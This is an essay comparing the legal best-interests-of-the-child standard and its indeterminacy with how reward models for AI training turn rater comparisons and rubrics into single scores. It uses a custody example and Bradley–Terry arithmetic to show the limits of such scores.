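# Learning rewards for values with no fixed answer: lessons from the child's best interests

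## The best-interests standard and reward models

The best-interests standard is the legal rule that a decision about a child must follow whatever is best for that child. Courts apply it when separating parents cannot agree on where a child should live and when the state proposes to take a child from home, among other cases. A reward model is software that gives a numerical score to each output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A training procedure then adjusts the system until its outputs score highly. Developers build reward models from ratings, and raters often have to judge qualities such as helpfulness or concern for a user's wellbeing. These qualities resemble a child's best interests in that people who understand a case equally well but hold different values can judge it differently.

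Lawyers have argued about that difficulty since the American law professor Robert Mnookin's *Child-Custody Adjudication* (1975) described the standard as indeterminate, meaning that it often yields no single correct answer. The two settings differ in that a judge decides one family's case and gives reasons, while a reward model uses what it learned from thousands of ratings to score outputs that nobody has rated.

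### The legal standard

The most widely applicable statement of the standard is Article 3 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), which came into force in September 1990. In all actions concerning children, whether by courts, welfare institutions, administrators or legislatures, "the best interests of the child shall be a primary consideration", wording that allows for other considerations too. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child explained in *General comment No. 14* (2013) that the child's interests have high priority when they conflict with other people's rights, but that decision-makers must still weigh those rights. For adoption, the Convention uses a stronger phrase, "the paramount consideration", which makes the child's interests the determining factor. Under the *Children Act 1989*, English courts must likewise treat the child's welfare as their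 "paramount consideration" in every question about a child's upbringing.

Courts use the standard in both child protection cases and private disputes, which Mnookin (2014), in *Child Custody Revisited*, insisted on keeping apart. In child protection, the state enforces minimum standards of parental behaviour and may supervise the child for years afterwards. In a private dispute, it provides a forum for two people, typically the parents, who cannot agree, and the judge usually has no further role once the case is over. A vague standard gives officials too much room to remove children from their families in child protection cases. Between parents, it makes the result of a trial hard to predict, which may encourage more litigation. English legislation nonetheless requires courts to consider the same factors for an opposed order between parents as for a care order, which places a child in the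 care of the local authority (Oxfordshire County Council, *Welfare Checklist*).

The best-interests standard also applies to medical treatment. When an illness has more than one possible treatment, or the outcome of treatment is uncertain, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants decision-makers to weigh the advantages of every treatment against its risks and side effects. They must also give weight to the child's views, according to the child's age and maturity.

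In custody disputes, the standard replaced simpler rules. Mnookin traces American law from a preference for fathers, through rules that depended on which spouse was at fault, to a preference for mothers. By 1975 a sex-neutral best-interests test was rapidly displacing the maternal preference, which Mnookin attributes to no-fault divorce, new ideas about sex roles and the women's movement. The old preferences rested on stereotypes, but they gave judges a starting point. Best interests was still the dominant test in 2014, despite decades of campaigning for presumptions of joint custody and for rules based on who had looked after the child.

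Many legislatures have tried to give the standard content by listing factors. Michigan's list is a typical one. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Child Custody Act of 1970* (1970), best interests means the "sum total" of twelve factors, among them:

- the emotional ties between the child and each party;
- each party's capacity to give love and guidance, and to provide food, clothing and medical care;
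- how long the child has lived in a stable, satisfactory environment, and the desirability of continuity;
- the permanence of the home on offer, as a family unit;
- the moral fitness and the health of the parties;
- the child's own reasonable preference, if the court thinks the child old enough to express one;
- each parent's willingness to support the child's relationship with the other;
- domestic violence.

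The twelfth factor is anything else the court considers relevant. Similar factors appear in child protection. *Determining the Best Interests of the Child* (Child Welfare Information Gateway, 2023) reproduces Florida's factors for choosing a placement, which include the stability of the child's current placement and the child's bond with the current or proposed caregiver.

The Michigan Act refers to a "sum total" of factors but contains no numbers, does not rank the factors, and does not say how much of one makes up for a shortfall in another. The UN Committee calls its own list "non-hierarchical" and adds that the weight of each element depends on the others. The judge therefore sets the weights in each case. The Committee defends this flexibility because children differ and knowledge of child development changes, but it concedes that flexibility has left room for abuse, with governments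 invoking best interests to justify racist policies and parents doing so to defend their own interests in custody disputes. Mnookin, drawing on the legal scholar Katharine Bartlett, is more critical of the lists, arguing that they do little to guide a judge because they include every factor that could bear on a child's welfare and most of those factors are open-ended.

### How ratings become a reward

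Some of an AI model's outputs have a ground truth, a correct answer they can be checked against. A program can check the solution to an equation, but not whether a reply to someone whose marriage is ending is tactful. For outputs like that reply, developers rely on human judgment, and the established technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to get a higher numerical reward.

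*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with a revision dated November 2026, divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' questions. Second, they collect preference data by showing raters a prompt with two outputs and asking them to mark the better one. After many comparisons, the developers fit a reward model to the data, using a formula that turns choices between pairs into a score for each output. Third, the language model, now called the policy, produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started.

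In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early programme for this approach, Leike, Krueger and colleagues based their case on the point that a rater only has to recognise a good answer, not write one. They separated learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the policy does. They assumed that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They expressly set aside whose preferences an AI system should follow and how to trade off one user's preferences against another's. This omission is understandable because they studied a single system serving a single user, but it matters much more once a developer pools ratings from many people to train a model that millions will use.

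The rating form matters too. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one output, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Early work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters had to favor one output, a task known as a forced choice. The researchers then reduced each rating to a binary signal before training the reward model, which discarded the strength of the preference. Lambert also points out that the winning output is often only better than the other one, not correct in any global sense, and that sometimes both are right or both are wrong.

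The rater is now often a language model. Collecting human preferences well can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and Lambert reports that many new projects use AI feedback instead. Nobody outside the leading developers knows what mixture of human and AI ratings goes into their latest models. In the simplest arrangement, a developer prompts a strong model to score an output or choose between two, and uses its answer in place of a person's.

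Increasingly the judge also works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way of turning a rubric into a reward:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the judge's score for the output on one criterion, such as correctness, clarity or safety, and each w is that criterion's weight. Some developers apply one fixed set of principles, a constitution, to every prompt, while others generate a new rubric for each. A language model can also write the rubric. Lambert reprints a prompt for generating testable criteria, each with a whole-number weight from 1 to 10. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), model-written rubrics typically come from one or a few calls under a single "universal evaluator" prompt.

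The formula is Michigan's "sum total" with the weights filled in. That makes a rubric easier to inspect than a judge's intuition, since anyone can see that safety counted for 8 and brevity for 2. But someone still has to decide how to set the weights. The UN Committee also asks judges to let the importance of each element depend on the rest, which a rubric can't do if its weights stay fixed while the scores change.

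Whether rubrics or comparisons capture expert judgment better is an open question. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a good test. Practising attorneys assessed AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, both with rubrics and by choosing between pairs. The researchers had prompted one model to write at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. Comparisons recovered that order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 means perfect agreement. Comparisons also took less than half the time. The gap was smaller for individual judgments, at 0.669 for comparisons and 0.542 for rubrics on a win-rate measure. The researchers had to create the quality levels because, as they explain, there is no ground truth independent of the method, and each method is itself a definition of quality. Their result is good evidence that experts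 can detect a deliberate difference in quality by comparing outputs, but it is little evidence about pairs with no intended order.

### Interests, instructions and preferences

A comparison records what a rater prefers, but an AI system might serve things other than a person's preferences. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several targets that researchers tend to conflate. For example, when a student tells a chatbot to write an essay, the instruction is to write it, but the intention may be to pass the course. The student's habits reveal a preference for not writing essays. The student's interest, meaning what is objectively best for that person, may lie in learning to write.

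Gabriel finds fault with each of the earlier targets. Instructions fail when a system takes them literally, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Preferences have deeper problems. Addicts prefer what hurts them, some people want to see others fail, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. Correcting preferences for ignorance and bad reasoning only partly helps, since a fully informed person can still choose a self-destructive goal.

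An account based on interests avoids many of these problems. Gabriel counts physical health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth among a person's interests, and thinks disagreement about these core elements is fairly narrow. Gabriel still considers the account incomplete, because stealing may be in someone's interest and yet be wrong, and because settling conflicts between people requires a further principle. Gabriel therefore favours moral principles that can combine respect for a person's directions with limits based on interests and rights.

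The best-interests standard is a rule about interests in this sense. A child's wishes count, but in Michigan they are one factor among twelve. A rater who judges which of two replies is better for a user's wellbeing is, like the judge, choosing on behalf of someone else, and should not simply mark the reply the user would enjoy more. Gabriel's optimism about agreement is harder to apply here, though. Nearly everyone accepts that close relationships and security are both good for a child, but they stop agreeing when a decision gives the child more of one and less of the other.

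### Two fit parents

Suppose the parents of a seven-year-old are separating, and both want the child to live mainly with them. Parent A has the closer bond with the child and did 42 hours of care a week. Parent B offers the more stable home and did 18 hours. Both are fit parents, and the child would be safe with either. The hours are invented and higher than usual. American mothers spent about 13.5 hours a week on childcare in 2011 and fathers 7.3, according to Pew Research Center figures that Mnookin cites. The split between the parents is not far from the usual one.

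Some custody cases are easy. Mnookin notes that if one home exposes a child to a serious risk of harm and the other does not, the choice is clear and the court needs no theory of what makes a good childhood. Strauss and Strauss, in a review of the 1973 book *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child*, say that Solomon also had the easy case when he threatened to cut a baby in two to find out which of two women was its mother, since only one of them had a just claim. In the hard cases, they say, each side has a claim and knows the rules in advance, so it can adapt its behavior to them.

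This case is hard to decide even with Michigan's list of factors. Emotional ties favour parent A, and the permanence of the home favours parent B. Continuity could favour either parent, depending on whether the judge considers who usually puts the child to bed or which house the child sleeps in. No factor counts hours of care, but parent A's lawyer would certainly cite the 42 hours, as evidence of the bond or under the clause for anything else relevant.

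Suppose the parents describe all this to an AI model and ask where the child should live. One output recommends parent A because of the bond, and another recommends parent B because of the stable home. Both get the facts right and are clear and kind. A rater compares them on a form that doesn't allow ties. A judge would also have to choose, but would give reasons, and the order would bind one family. The rater records only a preference, and training may spread its effect to every family that later asks something similar. What should the rater choose, and what should a reward model learn, when neither answer is correct?

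## Indeterminacy: when no option is the right answer

The claim that neither parent is the right answer needs an argument, because the parents, their lawyers and often the judge act as though one home is better for the child and the trial is a way to find out which. They could be right. Mnookin made the main argument against them in 1975, and its strength depends on distinguishing several kinds of difficulty that look much the same in a courtroom.

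### Four kinds of difficulty

A question is uncertain when it has an answer but the people involved don't know it. For example, they don't know whether the seven-year-old would settle within a year of moving in with parent B, but they would find out if the child moved.

A word is vague when it has clear cases but no sharp border. Michigan's courts, for example, consider how long a child has lived in a stable environment. A child who has spent seven years in one house has a stable environment, and a child who has moved eight times in two years does not, but no number of moves marks where stability ends. A legislature could remove this vagueness by picking a number, but judges would still not know how much stability matters compared with, say, a close bond.

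A question is contested when people with different values, who understand the case equally well, judge it differently. One judge might prefer a warm, slightly chaotic home for a child, while another might put order first. Such disagreement is a fact about people, and a survey could establish it.

A question is indeterminate when it has no single correct answer, even for someone who knew all the facts. Agreement or disagreement among judges does not prove whether a question is indeterminate. When two judges disagree, one may be wrong, and ten judges with similar upbringings might all choose parent B although neither the law nor the facts required it.

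We can define indeterminacy more exactly by considering every way of weighing a child's interests that the legal standard permits. If parent A comes out ahead under all of these weightings, parent A is the determinate answer, even if people disagree. If parent A comes out ahead under some and parent B under others, the standard does not determine an answer. A standard that permits more weightings is therefore less likely to determine an answer, and Michigan's Act, which does not rank its factors, seems to permit a great many.

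*Taming Chance* (Elster, 1987), a set of lectures on decisions by lot, groups uncertainty and indeterminacy with incommensurability, where no common scale can weigh the factors against each other, and indifference, where the options are equally good. The law professor Robert Burt thought custody disputes often fit this last condition. In a passage quoted in *Discretion, Rules, and Law* (Schneider, 1991), he compared the choice between parents to one between Tweedle-Dee and Tweedle-Dum. But parents A and B are not much alike, and the child would have a very different life with each, so the choice can matter enormously to the child even if it is indeterminate.

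### Mnookin's argument

Mnookin modelled the custody decision as a rational choice. The judge has to pick the alternative that is best for a particular child. To do that rationally, the judge would list the outcomes that might follow from each alternative, estimate how probable each outcome is, and give each one a utility, a number for how good it would be for the child. The expected utility (EU) of living with one parent is then:

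EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Each p is the probability of an outcome if the child lives with that parent, and each u is the utility of that outcome. The judge should choose the parent with the higher total. A rubric reward has the same form, but its scores are for an existing text, while the judge has to predict the child's future.

Mnookin's prediction argument is that judges usually can't estimate the p's with confidence. In most custody cases, he wrote, psychological theories "simply do not yield confident predictions" of the long-term effects of one arrangement or another. The many competing theories of human behaviour rested on radically different ideas of human nature, and there was no consensus that any of them was correct. Judges also lacked the facts they would need to apply a good theory. In Schneider's summary, a judge often knows too little about even the most basic aspects of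 a child's life with each parent.

A judge may need a precise forecast to choose between two parents, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose life with parent A is predictable and the judge gives it a utility of 7 out of 10. The move to parent B will either go well, which is worth 10, or badly, which is worth 2. If p is the chance that it goes well, the expected utility of parent B is 10p + 2(1 − p), which is higher than 7 only when p is above 0.625. If a psychologist can say only that p is between 0.4 and 0.8, the judge still cannot tell which parent has the higher expected utility.

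Mnookin's values argument is that even a judge who could predict outcomes accurately would have no settled way to choose the u's, because society "lacks any clear-cut consensus" about the values that make one outcome better than another. The judge would have to know whether to put a happy childhood ahead of the child's prospects as an adult, or happiness ahead of virtue, and psychologists can't answer those questions by studying more children.

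In 1975 Mnookin concluded that the question of what is best for a child is "usually indeterminate and speculative", and each adjective fits one of the two arguments. The prediction argument shows that the judge's answer is speculative because nobody knows the p's, though they may still have true values. Only the values argument could show that the question is indeterminate in the strict sense.

The values argument also needs the premise that the law does not choose between the competing values. Without that premise, a lack of consensus makes a question contested but not indeterminate. Mnookin supplied it, observing that custody statutes neither define the relevant values nor give them relative weights. If Michigan's legislature ranked its twelve factors, judges would have a determinate legal answer in many more cases, even if the public remained divided. Critics could still say that the legislature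 had ranked them wrongly. The law professor David Chambers, whom Schneider also quotes, doubted that a legislature could do better than adopt the majority's preferences, because a child's best interests, unlike distance or mass, have "no objective content".

Elster (1987), in *Solomonic Judgments*, reached a similar conclusion with a stricter test. As Schneider reports it, a decision problem in general has a determinate answer only if the decision-maker knows:

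- all the options;
- all the possible outcomes of each option;
- the probability of each outcome;
- the value of each outcome.

In a custody case the judge knows only the options. The condition about outcomes adds to Mnookin's argument, because a childhood can turn out in practically endless ways and a judge can't list them all. Elster concedes, though, that a judge may reasonably concentrate on a few plausible outcomes, so this is probably the least serious of the obstacles.

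Elster argued that young children cannot supply the values themselves, because they cannot form adequate preferences about their own upbringing. A judge who uses personal preferences instead is being paternalistic in a way that Elster found morally objectionable. Elster was more attracted to keeping the child's options open, so that the child grows up with as many potentialities as possible and enough autonomy to choose which to develop. In most cases, however, that goal would not favour either parent and could only rule out some parents as unfit. Elster therefore concluded that the best-interests principle has some content but is usually indeterminate once both parents are fit.

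### A judge with perfect forecasts

A thought experiment separates the prediction argument from the values argument. Suppose the judge receives a complete and accurate account of the child's future with each parent. With parent A, the child changes school twice and gets average marks, but is still close enough to parent A at thirty that they talk most evenings. With parent B, the child stays at one school, does well and keeps the same friends for years, but grows up rather reserved and sees both parents only on holidays. Nothing disastrous happens in either life. Every p in the sum is now 0 or 1, so the prediction argument no longer applies.

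The judge still has to decide which life is better for the child. Suppose the judge scores each life from 0 to 10 for closeness and for stability. Life with parent A gets 9 for closeness and 5 for stability, and life with parent B gets 6 and 9. If w is the share of the weight that goes to closeness, the totals are:

Parent A: 9w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 4w

Parent B: 6w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 3w

The totals are equal when w is 4/7, or about 0.57. A judge who gives closeness half the weight should choose parent B, by 7.5 to 7. A judge who gives it 70 per cent should choose parent A, by 7.8 to 6.9. Both judges have the same perfect information and both have done the arithmetic correctly. (The scores assume that closeness and stability fit on one scale, which anyone who thinks them incommensurable will deny.)

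People can also disagree about values without making the decision indeterminate. If every defensible weight for closeness lay between 0.6 and 0.8, parent A would win under all of them, even though the judges disagreed about the exact weight. The values argument succeeds only when some defensible weights favor parent A and others favor parent B.

This explains why Mnookin could call some cases easy without giving up the indeterminacy argument. If living with parent B would expose the child to violence, parent B's home might score 3 for closeness and 1 for stability, and parent A would win under every weighting. People agree about what is very bad for children even when they disagree about what is best. Mnookin counted a case as easy only if exactly one claimant was both well known to the child and safe. Many child protection cases fail this test because the child's home is far from ideal but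 a foster family of strangers also poses serious risks. Without the violence, the dispute between parents A and B fails it too, because the child knows both parents well and would be safe with either.

Chambers proposed a test for some of the remaining cases. When a child is too young to state a view, the judge should pick the placement that most children in a similar position experience more positively, both at the time and in hindsight. A judge with perfect forecasts might apply this test directly. But the test treats the child's experience as the value that counts, and a judge who cares about character or achievement would object to that. Chambers also accepted that judges might still find neither parent preferable.

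### The single best option in English law

English judges have taken the opposite view, most clearly in the Court of Appeal's *SL v SL* (2000), better known as *Re S*. The case concerned an adult, but English courts treat the welfare of an adult who cannot consent as paramount, much as they do when deciding for a child. S was a 29-year-old woman with severe learning difficulties who lived with her mother. Her heavy periods distressed her, and her mother worried that she might become pregnant after moving into residential care. The mother asked the High Court to declare that a hysterectomy would be lawful. The main alternative was a contraceptive coil, which doctors would insert under general anaesthetic and replace about every five years.

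The trial judge preferred the hysterectomy, held that both treatments were lawful, and left the mother to choose between them with the doctors. The judge relied on the *Bolam* test, which English courts use to decide whether a doctor has been negligent. A treatment passes if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts it, so more than one treatment can pass.

The Court of Appeal overturned the decision. The President of the Family Division, Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, held that *Bolam* only identifies the acceptable options. The court must then choose between them, and the best-interests test "ought, logically, to give only one answer". The court might have to try one treatment and then another, but at any moment one option would be best. Lord Justice Thorpe agreed that "only one treatment can be best". Both acknowledged that other judges had thought several courses could be lawful in the same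 case.

The court did not need this logic to allow the appeal, because the medical evidence was enough. None of the medical experts recommended going straight to surgery, and better treatments were on the way. A hysterectomy is irreversible, whereas trying the coil first left surgery available later. Thorpe's other reasons were practical. A family in distress needs certainty and finality, doctors need protection from legal proceedings, and a declaration that two treatments are lawful helps neither. These are good reasons for a court to name one treatment, but they do not show that one treatment was better than the other before the court named it. A rating form that doesn't allow ties also always produces one answer, whether or not one of the outputs is better.

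Holm and Edgar, two critics of the ruling, pointed out that even the standard theory of rational choice does not guarantee a single best option. Two options can have the same expected utility, and then both are best. People who agree on every probability and utility can also disagree about how much risk to accept. In the earlier example, if the move to parent B has a 70 per cent chance of going well, parent B has the higher expected utility, 7.6 to 7, but a judge who wants to avoid the worst outcome would still choose parent A. Holm and Edgar added that when the people involved hold different values, a court can name a best option only by treating one set of values as dominant, and they doubted that courts are generally justified in choosing the law's values. They thought a court should see its decision as a fallible, practical way of acting when reasonable people disagree.

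Others thought this criticism went too far. *Best Interests and Pragmatism* (2008) argues that the best-interests principle already embodies the practical style of judging that Holm and Edgar wanted to replace it with. *Best Interests, Public Interest, and the Power of the Medical Profession* (2008) defends a version of best interests that allows for differences in values and so suits a liberal society. Both replies may well save the principle, but they treat it as a way of reaching a reasonable decision, and neither supports the claim that logic allows only one answer.

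The claim may persist because it comforts judges, who would rather believe that a painful choice was the only correct one. Elster saw this as part of a general reluctance to admit uncertainty and indeterminacy: "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason."

### Answers that nobody can find

Someone could accept everything Mnookin wrote about ignorance and disagreement and still insist that every hard case has a single best option. Scientists are sure that some questions have exactly one answer, even though they have no way to find it. How best to balance closeness and stability might be such a question.

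The history of custody law gives this reply some support. In 1975 Mnookin thought society was right to discard its sex-based rules, along with the value judgments behind them. Anyone who agrees must think that some value judgments about children were mistaken even when most people shared them, and therefore that there are facts about the u's that people can get wrong.

But rejecting a bad reason for a weighting only rules out some weightings, and may still leave more than one. A preference for mothers based on stereotypes can be wrong even if there is no fact about whether closeness deserves more than 57 per cent of the weight. A prediction about the child is true or false depending on the child's later life, but anyone who believes in a hidden answer about values needs to explain what would make that answer true, and custody statutes that give no weights don't help. Without such an explanation,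 indeterminacy is the more plausible account of cases like that of parents A and B, though nobody has proved it.

Elster argued that even if a custody dispute has a hidden right answer, searching for it hurts the child. In the passages that Schneider quotes, Elster weighed the conjectural long-term effects of living with one parent or the other against the certain pain of a custody battle. He thought a detailed inquiry is justified only if courts can often say, with high probability, that the better placement will benefit the child substantially more than the litigation hurts. Elster doubted that they can, and suggested drawing lots instead.

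### The case for discretion

Schneider gave a different defense of the best-interests standard, based on what would replace it. Schneider conceded that the critics might be right about how to write custody law, but argued that any rule covering millions of families will be incomplete or ambiguous, and in some cases unfair. Judges need discretion to deal with those cases. Schneider defined a judge as having discretion when the judge has consulted all the relevant legal materials and the law still allows either decision.

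By this definition, American law was full of discretion. In family law alone, Schneider found judges gaining discretion over how to divide a couple's property and which households count as families, while legislatures were replacing discretion with guidelines for child support. Reformers had repeatedly tried to get rid of discretion and given up. Schneider also argued that judges are less free than they look, because the law constrains their discretion in many ways. As a compromise, Schneider recommended that legislatures and courts look for recurring patterns of cases, write rules for those, and leave the rest to judges. Over time this would produce a common law of custody.

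This is a good answer to critics who think discretion is abnormal, but it does not refute the indeterminacy claim. Schneider's definition of discretion comes close to restating that claim, since it describes cases in which the law does not settle the result. Schneider also adds a way for the law to become more determinate. If courts repeatedly held that a strong bond outweighs a change of school, they would rule out some of the weightings that the statute permits, and a case that was once open would have a legal answer. The courts would have created that answer by deciding cases, and need not have discovered anything about children.

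Until such rules develop, the unfairness that worried Mnookin remains. Two families with the same facts can get opposite results. A judge's decision can rest on predictions and preferences that the judge never states and may not be aware of, so the losing parent cannot challenge them.

### Mnookin's second look

When Mnookin reread the 1975 article for a symposium in 2014, both arguments still held, and none of the other contributors disputed them. Psychologists still could not predict how an arrangement would affect a particular child over the long term, although some continued to make such predictions. Emery and Emery (2014), in *Who Knows What Is Best for Children?*, found that there was still no widely accepted definition of children's best interests, and thought that new statutory definitions mostly reflected the struggle between advocates for fathers and advocates for mothers. More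 recently, Buss (2025), in *How Do We Decide What Is in Children's Best Interests?*, observes that many of the rights and values in the UN Convention conflict with one another.

Mnookin clarified that the expected-utility model was a tool for exposing the gaps in the standard, and had never thought that judges actually decide that way. Using Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, Mnookin argued that an indeterminate standard encourages judges to think the fast way. An Iowa appeal court had acknowledged this kind of thinking in 2010, when it wrote that trial judges often come away with a "gut feeling" about which parent is the better fit and may find it hard to explain why.

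Some of Mnookin's recommendations changed. For disputes between parents, he now favoured the approximation rule, which divides a child's time in proportion to each parent's past caretaking. He also had doubts about a rule from 1975 that natural parents should prevail over other claimants if they were safe and the child saw them as parents. He had justified the rule by appealing to broadly shared social values, but the law professor Nancy Polikoff then raised the case of two women who have brought up a child together since birth, when only one of them is the biological mother. Mnookin was no longer sure that any shared value supported preferring the biological mother. The rule had looked determinate because people agreed about what a parent was, and it became less determinate as family life and attitudes changed.

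### What more data could settle

More data could at least partly fix the problem that the prediction argument describes. Long-term studies of children in different arrangements and better information about each family would improve the p's, sometimes enough to decide the case. If good evidence showed that moving to parent B would very likely leave the child both lonelier and less settled, judges who weigh closeness and stability differently would all choose parent A.

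More data could not solve the problem that the values argument describes. When one home is better for closeness and the other for stability, a judge with a more accurate forecast would know more exactly what the child would gain and lose in each. But someone would still have to decide how much weight to give closeness and stability, either a legislature by statute or a judge case by case.

Ratings of AI outputs divide in the same way. If two raters disagree about the advice to parents A and B because one of them missed a factual error, checking the facts should settle it. If they disagree because one cares more about the bond and the other about the stable home, another thousand ratings would show how many people hold each view, but the developer would still have to decide what the reward model should learn from that split.

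## Incomparable factors and changing children: the limits of a single score

Two judges can disagree about parents A and B because they weigh closeness and stability differently. But a single judge with settled values may also be unable to say which home is better. Comparing 5 + 4w with 9 − 3w requires a number w for how much closeness matters. A judge can care about both factors, know how much of each the two homes offer, and still have no such number.

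### Factors with no common scale

The law professor Elizabeth Scott and the psychologist Robert Emery argue in *Gender Politics and Child Custody* (2014) that the key factors in custody decisions are "inherently incommensurable". In their example, which closely resembles the case of parents A and B, one parent claims the closer bond with the child, the other claims to be more stable emotionally, and nobody can say how to weigh the two claims. Legislatures leave the factors unranked because they assume that the importance of each varies from family to family. Minnesota's statute forbids judges to pick one factor and ignore the rest, and some courts have treated too much emphasis on a single factor as an abuse of discretion.

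For each factor, the judge must decide how much it matters, both in general and for this child, and how well the evidence proves it. Scott and Emery conclude that the weights will often rest on a subjective value judgment, and they see the same problem in Mnookin's point that judges must choose the values that decide a case. They don't think psychologists can solve this problem, because psychologists aren't trained to compare such factors either.

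This describes the judge's position well, but it does not show that the two homes have no ranking. Scott and Emery allow that an omniscient judge could perhaps choose the right criteria in each case, so part of their complaint is about proof. People also often rank things without a common scale. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang points out that no unit measures what both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement contribute to someone's well-being, yet the achievement obviously contributes more. Similarly, a judge doesn't need a common unit for closeness and stability to see that a violent home is worse than a safe one. Showing that a judge cannot rank two good homes takes a further argument.

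### A small gain that settles nothing

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, traces the small-improvement argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. Suppose someone tries a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea. If the coffee and the original tea were exactly equal, the more fragrant tea would also have to taste better than the coffee. But the drinker may well find that it doesn't, in which case the coffee and the original tea were not equal.

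Suppose the judge with perfect forecasts thinks neither home is better for the child. Parent A's work schedule then changes, so parent A can collect the child from school on Fridays. The child would enjoy this, so home A has become slightly better. A judge who found the original choice hard would probably find it just as hard now.

Write A⁺ for home A with the free Fridays, and X ≻ Y for "X is better for the child than Y". The judge holds that:

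1. neither A ≻ B nor B ≻ A;
2. A⁺ ≻ A;
3. it is not the case that A⁺ ≻ B.

Suppose each home has a score s, and X ≻ Y exactly when s(X) > s(Y). By judgment 1, neither A nor B has the higher score, so s(A) = s(B). By judgment 2, s(A⁺) > s(A). Then s(A⁺) > s(B), so A⁺ ≻ B, which contradicts judgment 3 whatever numbers we choose for the scores.

Under the weighted sums, the two homes tie for a judge whose weight is exactly 4/7, so that judge would have to send the child to parent A because of the Fridays.

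A range of weights fits the judgments better. Suppose the judge applies the test for indeterminacy to a range of reasonable-seeming weights for closeness, say 0.5 to 0.65, so that a home is better only if it wins at every weight. Home B wins at 0.5, as before, and home A wins at 0.65, by 7.6 to 7.05, so neither is better. If the Fridays raise home A's closeness from 9 to 9.1, the improved home, A⁺, beats A at every weight but still loses to B at 0.5. A larger gain, such as a rise in home A's stability from 5 to 6.5, would make it better than home B across the whole range. The judge therefore can't rank some pairs of homes but can still decide many cases.

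### Equal, unsure or already decided

Someone might answer that the two homes are roughly equal. If this means that the judge can't detect small differences, Chang's reply is to increase the gain until it is clear and ask again. It could also mean that one home counts as better only if its score is higher by more than some margin m. That works for the case so far, since with m = 1, scores of 7 for A, 7.5 for B and 8.2 for A⁺ fit all three judgments.

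But home B can gain too. Suppose parent B's street gets a playground, and call the improved home B⁺. It is better than B, but the judge does not think it better than A. Then:

s(A⁺) > s(A) + m ≥ s(B⁺) > s(B) + m ≥ s(A⁺)

The first and last terms are the same, and a number can't be greater than itself. So margins don't work for a judge who stays undecided after a small gain on either side. The philosopher Derek Parfit used "rough equality" for a looser relation that doesn't follow the logic of exact equality, but adopting it means giving up ordinary scores.

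A more serious reply is that one home is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the judge doesn't know which. Judgments 1 and 3 would then only reflect the judge's ignorance, so they wouldn't contradict anything. Chang answers with the example of the drinks, because people know better than anyone else which of two drinks tastes better to them. For cases where people lack that authority, Chang imagines a hiring committee that studies the work of two philosophers thoroughly and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, and anyone who thinks it is mistaken should explain why careful people make this mistake so often.

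The answer is less convincing for custody than for tea, because a judge has no special authority over what is good for a child, and there is much that real judges don't know. But the judge in the example has perfect forecasts, so any remaining ignorance must be about values. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Wang thinks the choice would still be hard if the student could foresee exactly what each option would achieve. A minority of philosophers disagree and think that all such choices are hard only because the chooser is ignorant of something.

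A judge has to sign an order, but the order doesn't establish that the judge ranked the options. An economist might infer a ranking from it, but Wang explains that the theory of revealed preference assumes people either rank any two options or are indifferent between them, so it can't be used to show that they do. The choices may also be circular, in which case they don't form a ranking. For example, a judge who picks arbitrarily in hard cases might choose A over B in one case and B over A⁺ in another, while always choosing A⁺ over A.

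Philosophers also disagree about the relation between the two homes. Many say the homes are incomparable. Chang says they are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If home A became worse in small steps, with slightly less patience each time, it would eventually be clearly worse than home B, and therefore comparable to it. Chang doubts that one small step in a single respect could make an incomparable pair comparable, so she concludes that the homes were comparable from the start. Parity would still allow a reasoned decision, but it would not give each home a score.

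### One number per output

A reward model does give every output a score, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers output X to output Y depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

Suppose reply A recommends parent A, reply B recommends parent B, and reply A⁺ is reply A plus the phone number of a mediation service. A rater can't rank A and B, and the form doesn't allow ties, so the rater picks each half the time. The same happens with A⁺ and B. Between A⁺ and A, the rater picks A⁺ 95 per cent of the time.

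If the data contain the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.66 for B and 1.33 for A⁺. The table shows how well these rewards match the rater's choices.

| Comparison | Rater's choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 50% | 66% |
| A⁺ over B | 50% | 66% |
| A⁺ over A | 95% | 79% |

The reward model has learned two preferences the rater doesn't have and understated the one the rater does have. Training on these rewards would favour A⁺, so the AI model's choice of which parent to recommend would depend on a phone number. Further training might lead the model to add the phone number to reply B too, but then some other detail could determine the recommendation.

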